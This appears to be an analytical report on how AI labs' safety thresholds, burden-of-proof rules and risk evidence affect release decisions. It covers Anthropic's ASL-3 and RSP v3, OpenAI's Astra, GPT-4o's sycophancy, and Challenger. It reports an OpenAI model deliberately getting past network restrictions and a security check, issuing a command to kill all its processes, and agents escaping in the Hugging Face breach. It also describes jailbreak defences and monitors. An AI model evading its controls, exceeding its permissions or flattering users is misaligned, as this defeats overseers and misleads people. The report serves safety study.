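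The change also placed the *burden of proof* on the company. This is the rule for who must show what when the evidence is inconclusive, and it can matter more than the test. Suppose one company requires extra safeguards only if a model is more likely than not to be dangerous. In the worked example, a single alarm puts the probability of danger at only 14%, so the safety team would need a second, independent alarm before the safeguards were required.

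Now suppose that another company requires the safeguards unless staff can show that the probability is below 1%. The starting estimate of 2% is already too high, so the company needs the safeguards whether a test raises an alarm or nobody runs one. Only a clean result, which lowers the estimate to about 0.5%, removes the requirement. The launch owner therefore has a reason to want a test, whereas at the first company a test could only cause the owner problems.

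A strict burden of proof makes a company act on false alarms, and the example had 98 of them. If each alarm leads to a fix that costs 5, the unnecessary fixes cost 490 in total. If each alarm leads the company to cancel a launch worth 50, the unnecessary cancellations cost 4,900. A company can therefore act on doubt when the fix is inexpensive, but will find the same standard much harder to keep when it has to cancel launches.

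### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In early 2025 its models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 added protections against people who want help with weapons and against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Staff judged that model far enough below the CBRN threshold to release under ASL-2, but they noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons and expected its successors to come close to the threshold. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory and expected to need practice running them.

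The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, and it announced the ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). In the system card, Anthropic describes releasing the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the existing ASL-2 standard.

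The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that screen users' requests and Opus 4's responses and block a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. They were meant to make "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's protections, hard to find. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks, planned to fix any new ones within days or weeks, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. It expected the classifiers to need only moderate extra computing power and to block some legitimate requests by mistake.

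The remedy cost much less than cancelling the launch would have, and it was reversible. Anthropic kept testing Opus 4 and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if the results were reassuring. Both features make it easier for an executive to accept "we cannot rule it out" as sufficient reason to act.

The results on Opus 4 were less clearly pivotal. Anthropic had committed to the stronger protections before it had those results, so it might have applied them even after much weaker scores. The results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more likely to have been pivotal, because they prompted Anthropic to prepare the protections when no launch depended on them.

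The company also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, eight days before the launch, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The explanation is plausible for that threat, but the company still met a standard it had just made easier. No outside body could object because such policies are voluntary, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out at the time.

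### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra in August 2026, with larger consequences for its research. Its testers had worked under tighter rules since the Hugging Face breach in July.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI pauses some uses of its models in research, and later certain frontier training for two weeks |
| August 7 | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
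| August 18 | It discloses the two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | It designates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It begins the release |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its preliminary conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of tests. It isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release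 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

The final designation came 25 days later. By then testers had replaced a public benchmark, which they suspected had leaked into the training data, with a newer one of their own. Experts had also watched the model find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI had already tightened controls because of the earlier, uncertain finding. If it had waited for this proof, Astra would have spent those 25 days under weaker controls. On September 1, the company confirmed the danger and declared the safeguards adequate in the same post, so the confirmation caused no delay.

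The August 7 finding did not prompt all of OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that this was its first such pause for safety reasons. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face, but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused the training after the breach to harden its systems. The finding is more clearly linked to the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI gives it as the reason it began monitoring all use of the model with tools, beyond training and evaluation. On August 18, a significant number of projects were still waiting to meet the new security standard.

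To release Astra, OpenAI had to show that it could contain the dangers of attackers using the model and of the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. On misuse by attackers, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch some of the rest. To check for harmful actions nobody had asked for, testers planted decoy targets in a simulation of the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

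OpenAI concluded that these measures were sufficient, but it had not set a required figure in advance. A result of 91.5% could be a success or a failure, depending on how many attackers try and how well the other layers work. The rule therefore defined when OpenAI needed safeguards much more strictly than it defined when those safeguards were sufficient.

AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on September 3, under the name GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, and that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

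### Clauses about competitors

In both cases the company could build the safeguards its rule required within weeks or months. Such a rule is harder to follow when the safeguards would take years, or when nobody knows how to build them, and a rival is moving ahead. Both companies wrote exceptions for that situation.

OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but it also makes the least careful company the reference point, so it requires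 very little if that company has almost no safeguards.

Anthropic's exception became broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any competitor that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. This clause was easier to invoke than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic could rely on a forecast of what a rival would do.

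Both exceptions rely on marginal-risk reasoning. This reasoning is sound for a single company that takes its rivals' behaviour as given, but it can lead to a bad result when two careful companies both use it.

Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, each release is worth 50, and both companies care about all of the harm, whoever suffers it. The first model released has a 14% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so its expected harm is 140. The second adds only a tenth as much, or 14, because attackers already have most of what they need from the first.

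If the rival holds back, releasing is worth 50 − 140 = −90, so each company prefers to hold back too. If the rival releases, releasing too adds 50 − 14 = 36, so each prefers to release. When both release, the total is 100 − 154 = −54, compared with 0 when both hold back. Each company has judged its own contribution correctly and responded correctly to what it expected of the other. A company that expects its rival to release will therefore release too, despite its own evidence of risk.

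Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which credible evidence about the rival's safeguards can change a release decision as much as evidence about the company's own model. Each side also has reason to be careful about forecasts, since a launch owner who wants to release has an incentive to predict that the competitor will release.

### Anthropic ends its commitment to pause

In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic restated its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

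The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It moved the more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the industry. Under the policy's appendix, whether Anthropic will delay a model now depends partly on its competitors. The first two rows below apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

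| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over all competitors | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes the lead is significant |
| All relevant competitors can make such an argument | Matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
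| A competitor is close behind, or ahead, with weaker safeguards | No specific commitment | Not specified |

Anthropic's main reason is a version of the assurance game. It argues that if one responsible developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

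The second reason, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. When a test result can have such severe consequences, the people interpreting it are under pressure, particularly if the result is ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, argued that the highest security standards were not currently achievable, and did not expect sufficient regulation. He acknowledged that the move away from pausing unilaterally was the largest change in the new version.

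In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised risk reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. Each report must state the level of risk in absolute terms, even where the company thinks its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to promote regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This gives the board and the trust a veto they did not have under the 2025 procedure.

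The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves nothing to stop a release. In his view, the old safety levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would either do something expensive or admit that it had not. He thinks a "strong argument" cannot do this if Anthropic judges the argument's strength itself. He also notes that the appendix omits the most likely situation, a strong competitor with worse safeguards, and worries that a company with no commitment to pause will not maintain the practical ability to do so.

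His claim that there is no gate before release is slightly overstated, since the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployments. But the policy doesn't set any fixed result that would require the officer to refuse. An adviser at Anthropic who could once have pointed to the commitment now has to persuade the decision-makers that the risk outweighs the benefits, an argument that a rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

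Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old commitment would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead. They also fear other companies will weaken their commitments without adding similar reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for competitors meant Anthropic had never promised to do so unconditionally. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

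They compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would reward staff for arguing that the marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its reasoning, which is the option they prefer. But staff who want a launch can still argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't, and the main new obstacle is that they have to convince the board and the Trust.

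The disagreement is about what a company gains when a risk finding does not automatically block a release. thezvi reports Karnofsky's view that risk reports will be more honest because they cannot block anything. That is probably right, but it also means that an honest report changes a release only if someone with the power to change it reads the report and chooses to act.

### When the rules held and when they changed

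Astra is the strongest evidence that a rule can protect findings from pressure. OpenAI had written down the Critical threshold long before a launch depended on it. When the first doubtful results came in, the company restricted work on its most advanced model within a day. Defenders of such rules can also point to ASL-3, where the prospect of reaching a threshold led Anthropic to build safeguards for a model it had not yet tested. These effects are easy to miss because by the time of the launch, nobody has to object.

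The timing of the revisions is the strongest evidence on the other side. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, and removed its pause commitment before any finding had triggered a pause. Axios reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework once its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the framework described. Late revisions need not be a response to pressure, since companies learn most about a threshold as they get close to it. But pressure is also greatest then, so an outsider cannot tell from the date alone whether a revision came from learning or from pressure.

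Whether the companies followed their rules seems to have depended more on how burdensome the rules were than on how firmly they were worded. Both companies followed their rules when the rules required safeguards they could finish in weeks or months. Anthropic changed its rule when it saw that the rule might one day require an indefinite pause. None of these cases shows a company permanently abandoning a finished model because of its own threshold, although OpenAI did postpone GPT-6.1 Astra.

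A company that drops a commitment may still hold back. In June 2026 Anthropic released what Axios describes as a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and called the approach deliberately conservative. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic later delayed pre-training for six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incident. Executives who are worried enough can act without a rule, so a rule matters most when they are not. Voluntary policies are weakest in that case because the same executives can propose changing them.

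At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. A waiting period of several months would make it harder to change the rule in response to a particular result, because the model that prompted the amendment would usually have to meet the old standard. thezvi will not call the policy's promises commitments until changing them requires a slower, clearly defined procedure. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain capability, whether or not marginal risk is a factor in the decision.

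Outside enforcement would penalize companies more directly for breaking a rule. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had missed signs of its agents escaping while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified. If courts begin to hold companies to their safety assurances, breaking a written rule will become more expensive, and companies may respond by writing vaguer rules.

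A threshold shared by all the leading companies would deal with the competitor problem, since none of them would lose ground by obeying it. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed one that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels. OpenAI had already suggested putting the burden of proof on the developer for its own training runs, and this proposal would extend that burden to its rivals.

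The proposal specifies a capability, a consequence and a burden of proof, but its test is weak. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because the company calculates them with internal code, and that OpenAI has not said who would enforce the limits.

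## What makes risk evidence persuasive to executives

A written threshold helps an adviser only if the company has foreseen the danger. OpenAI's thresholds cover weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research, so the company had no rule to follow in April 2025, when some of its staff thought a new version of ChatGPT flattered people too much. They could argue only from their evidence, and OpenAI launched it anyway. About a year later, OpenAI cut off its own staff's access to a new model because of what the model had done while they were using it.

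### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, every few months. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and included more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say.

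OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. Automated tests measured its performance in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers talked to it at length in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block the launch, but most of them covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff used their tests of deception and false statements mainly to track progress. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

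The update's automated results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its specification for model behaviour discouraged it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

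The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them too much. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the *New York Times* in November, gives a fuller account of what staff had said before the launch. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One that staff called HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

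Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to HH. One member said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI had written in May that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. That statement and the account of the Slack discussion could both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. In that case, staff had identified sycophancy, but the people approving the launch may have heard only that the model felt off. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists who authorised the release and what internal reports existed among the questions OpenAI had left open.

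The numbers in favour of HH were also less reassuring than they looked. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and researchers at MIT had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But a rise in daily use could reflect either a better product or growing dependence, and the A/B test did not show which.

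The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which staff called GG, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman publicly described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users' complaints were enough to get the worst version removed when an adequate replacement was available, but OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

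OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised specific tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users willing to give feedback. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

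The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. In hindsight, he was clearly right about this update. Whether vibe checks should take priority in general depends on how often the same testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they object to half of those, their unease is weak evidence about any particular update. OpenAI could find out by recording the testers' verdict before each launch and comparing it with the outcome. That record would also give the testers a number to set against the A/B results.

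### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI had allowed staff limited use of it while monitoring its actions.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to report its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on a public website. The model found a way past its network restrictions and posted them there. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check stopped it, the model worked around the check, and both its comments to the user and its reasoning record showed that this was deliberate.

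OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access because of the incidents, then used them to write new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the model's full sequence of actions and can interrupt it, because each step may look harmless even when the sequence isn't. Finally, it gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

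To test the safeguards, OpenAI staff put the model back into a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all those it missed as low severity. The company then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This evidence had advantages over the testers' unease about GPT-4o. Staff could point to particular actions, the instructions that forbade them and the model's own explanation for taking them. They could also show that earlier models had behaved differently in the same situation. But the decision was also easier because the model had only a limited group of internal users, so pausing it disappointed some researchers but took nothing away from the public. The episode therefore doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to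 the same logs if the model had been its main product.

OpenAI's response was also narrow. It repaired the deployment in which it saw the problem, but a danger of the same general kind appeared that month in the Hugging Face breach, which came from a test environment without the same monitoring. An adviser with a convincing incident may find it easy to get that problem fixed but much harder to get the company to look for others.

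### Challenger and the demand for proof

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint before hot gas got through. At the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the rings had been at an estimated 53°F (12°C), and gas had passed the main ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

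The contractor's engineers presented their case against launching Challenger to NASA by telephone, using charts they had sent ahead, some of them handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that listeners had asked him to quantify his concern. He told them he had no data to do so, but knew that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

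Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, its representative at the launch site, told the Commission that the company did so because the temperature data were inconclusive. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

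Lund had supported his engineers at the start of the evening. When the Commission asked why he had changed his mind, he said that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but this time it had tried to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that no engineer could have met this standard. Five of the joints held even on that morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

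Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the charts. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that the engineers had the right theory but almost never compared damage with temperature. They gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier launches and left out the launches without damage, which would have shown what happened in warmer weather. Tufte drew the graph he thought they needed, plotting a damage score against temperature for each launch. The coldest launch scores 11 and the one at 75°F scores 4. He wrote that with such a graph, no one would have dared to launch. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini went further and claimed that the graph would have removed all doubt from each manager's mind.

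*Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002), the reply to Tufte, points out that the engineers did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them, along with other data, in September 1985 and received nothing. The engineers knew the temperature of the rings for only two flights. Tufte's graph also mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, which could differ by 11°F, and combines several kinds of damage in one score. The engineers were worried mainly about gas getting past a ring that had not sealed in time. On that measure the cold launch was clearly worse, leaving coal-black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while the warm launch left light grey traces along arcs of 30 to 40 degrees.

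The engineers' other test results were mixed. Thompson had squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart to see how quickly the rubber sprang back. It never lost contact at 100°F (38°C), but it lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F (10°C). But four boosters fired on the ground with rings at 47 to 50°F had not leaked. The engineers had also lost an earlier argument. They believed the shuttle should stay grounded until the fault was found and fixed, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign. They therefore recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature of any earlier flight. This was prudent, but it made it easy to ask what was special about that temperature.

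Boisjoly had a personal stake in the reply, but it is convincing about what the engineers knew. He and his co-authors concede that the presentation could have been better. Tufte's claim that a better one would have stopped the launch is much harder to accept, because the original charts had already convinced Thiokol's managers to back the recommendation against launching. They reversed it only after NASA objected. A manager who wanted proof of failure could have rejected a graph too, because it would have had to extrapolate to 29°F from launches at 53°F and above.

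Accounts also differ on whether NASA demanded such proof. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, remembered the call as much like an ordinary readiness review. But Lund and Boisjoly both described the reversal, and Lund had no obvious reason to invent a story in which he failed to notice it.

The warning against launching Challenger did not reach the officials who approved the launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall centre, testified that he had decided not to take it higher. The Rogers Commission concluded that those officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. An intermediary can therefore block a warning that the decision-maker might have accepted.

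### Experiments on ignored warnings

Researchers who study failing software projects call what happened to Boisjoly the "deaf effect", in which a manager does not hear, ignores or overrules bad news and carries on. In *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, Sarens and Nuijten (2016) review experiments on this effect and add 11 cases described by internal auditors, whose job is to give managers an independent assessment of a project. The auditors picked cases they remembered easily, so the cases illustrate how managers dismiss warnings but not how often they do so.

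In one experiment, 105 undergraduates each played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems. They had to decide whether to put the system into use or hold it for further testing, much like the choice before a model launch. The researchers varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Sarens and Nuijten summarise the early work as showing that warnings had less effect when they came from a less credible source, such as an auditor known for false alarms. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* found in another laboratory experiment that both the reporter's credibility and assigned role mattered. People who doubted the reporter saw the message as less relevant and the risk as smaller.

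This fits the GPT-4o case fairly well. The Model Behavior team had an official role, but that role concerned the chatbot's tone, so when the team raised a problem that could harm users, the company could easily treat the objection as a matter of taste.

A manager's relationship with the person giving a warning also affects how the manager takes it. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, ran two experiments that presented the messenger as either a partner or an opponent. People who saw the messenger as a partner considered the same kind of warning more relevant, perceived more risk and were less willing to continue the project. *Can nudging with descriptive norms help internal auditors stop runaway information systems* builds on this by combining work on the relationship with changes to the wording of the warning.

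A 2004 study cited by Sarens and Nuijten compared managers with students and found that senior managers were especially inclined to disregard unfavourable information when a project was nearly finished. Many tests of an AI model cannot start until the model is nearly finished, so executives get the results when they may be least willing to listen.

These experiments are limited because student volunteers risk nothing by making a bad choice, and a delayed software project is far less dangerous than some AI models. More importantly, the experiments mostly varied who gave the warning and how well the two sides got on. They show that the messenger matters, but they don't compare a vivid incident with a table of scores.

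Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. They argue that managers judge near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, even if the calculated risk is the same. In one experiment, they gave participants the same data on failures but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Hearing about the near misses should not make someone who reasons from the data alone more willing to take risks.

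Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people's response to a near miss depended on how they interpreted it. The studies asked people about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig facing a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not occurred underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

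The shuttle's history fits the complacent pattern. Before *Challenger*, NASA's booster manager had waived an O-ring launch restriction six times in a row, and each flight had come back safely. OpenAI mostly avoided this mistake with its long-running model, pausing access even though the incidents had apparently done little damage. Its list of low-severity failures is less reassuring. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end in its computing environment, but the command timed out. The damage would probably have been small, so the grade may be fair, but an executive who reads "low severity" should ask whether the grade describes what happened or what could have happened.

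### Which features of the evidence seem to matter

The cases allow a rough comparison of five features that an adviser can try to build into a warning.

| Case | Concrete incident | Comparison | Stated severity | Reproducibility | Available fix | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before launch | Testers' impressions of flattery | Change in tone | None reported | No specific test | Keep the old version | Launch |
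| GPT-4o after launch | Many users' conversations | Earlier version | None published | Many users met the same behaviour | Restore an old version | Rollback |
| Long-running model | Logged breaches in internal use | Earlier models gave up | Published only for the remaining failures | Staff replayed the situations after the pause | New monitoring and training | Pause, then limited access |
| *Challenger* | Gas leaks on earlier flights | Flights at 53°F and 75°F | Loss of the crew, but no probability | Plate tests and ground firings disagreed | Wait for warmer weather | Launch |

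The view that concrete incidents persuade executives has the best support. OpenAI overrode an unfavorable impression of GPT-4o but reversed course within days, once it had thousands of real conversations to look at. Incidents in use also led it to pause the long-running model, which prior tests had not. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this fed an internal debate about Replika, a chatbot companion app that used the model, and that the two companies eventually parted ways. But Krueger's results may not have caused the split, and in the other cases the incident came with further pressure. The GPT-4o conversations were public and embarrassing, so OpenAI learned from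 them about its reputation as well as about the model. Concrete evidence also failed to persuade in the *Challenger* case, where the engineers had photographs of the blackened grease and still lost the argument.

There is moderate evidence that comparing a model with its predecessor helps persuade executives. Anthropic prepared stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 after seeing improvement in its predecessor, and OpenAI stressed that its long-running model persisted where earlier models had given up. A comparison helps executives because they already know how they treated the older model. It is also easy for opponents to attack. The engineers' contrast between a cold and a warm flight became much less persuasive as soon as someone observed that both had leaked, and they needed a measure of how much worse the cold one was. Companies also compare models before launches that go ahead without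 changes, and nobody has counted those launches.

The evidence that stating a risk's severity persuades executives is weak. Boisjoly had written in July 1985 that a leak in the wrong joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", so NASA and Thiokol could hardly have misunderstood the stakes. They wanted to know how likely a catastrophe was, and he could not tell them. OpenAI took severity into account when it restored access to the long-running model, but by then it also had evidence that the safeguards caught most of the bad behaviour.

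There is little direct evidence that reproducibility persuades executives to stop. OpenAI replayed the incidents only after it had paused the model, so the replays mattered for the decision to resume. It also warned that the model would not always misbehave in the same way twice. Thompson's plate test was easy to repeat, but the ground firings gave managers a repeatable result that supported going ahead. A reproducible finding still helps an adviser because colleagues who doubt it can check it, as with the verifiable evidence in the theory of biased advice. It may be more useful for keeping a decision in place than for obtaining one.

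Every case in the table had a feasible fix, so the availability of one can't explain why OpenAI acted in two of them and launched in another. For GPT-4o, keeping the old version would have been simpler than restoring an old one after the launch. The evidence that a feasible fix matters comes mostly from calculations about safeguards that are easy to add, and from cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI added protections on uncertain evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra. The burden a fix places on the person who has to approve it also matters. A rule against launching the shuttle below 53°F would have applied to later flights too, so accepting it meant more than waiting for one warmer day. In an interview, the Commission's staff attributed to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, the remark that the shuttle could not launch until April on those terms.

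Researchers could test all five features with the method they have used to study messengers. They could give experienced managers launch files that describe the same underlying risk, and randomly vary whether each file contains an incident, a comparison, a probability, a replay or a priced fix. A company could do something similar with its past launch files, but it would have to include the warnings that executives rejected and those that turned out to be wrong.

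### Would proof of misbehaviour stop a model's use?

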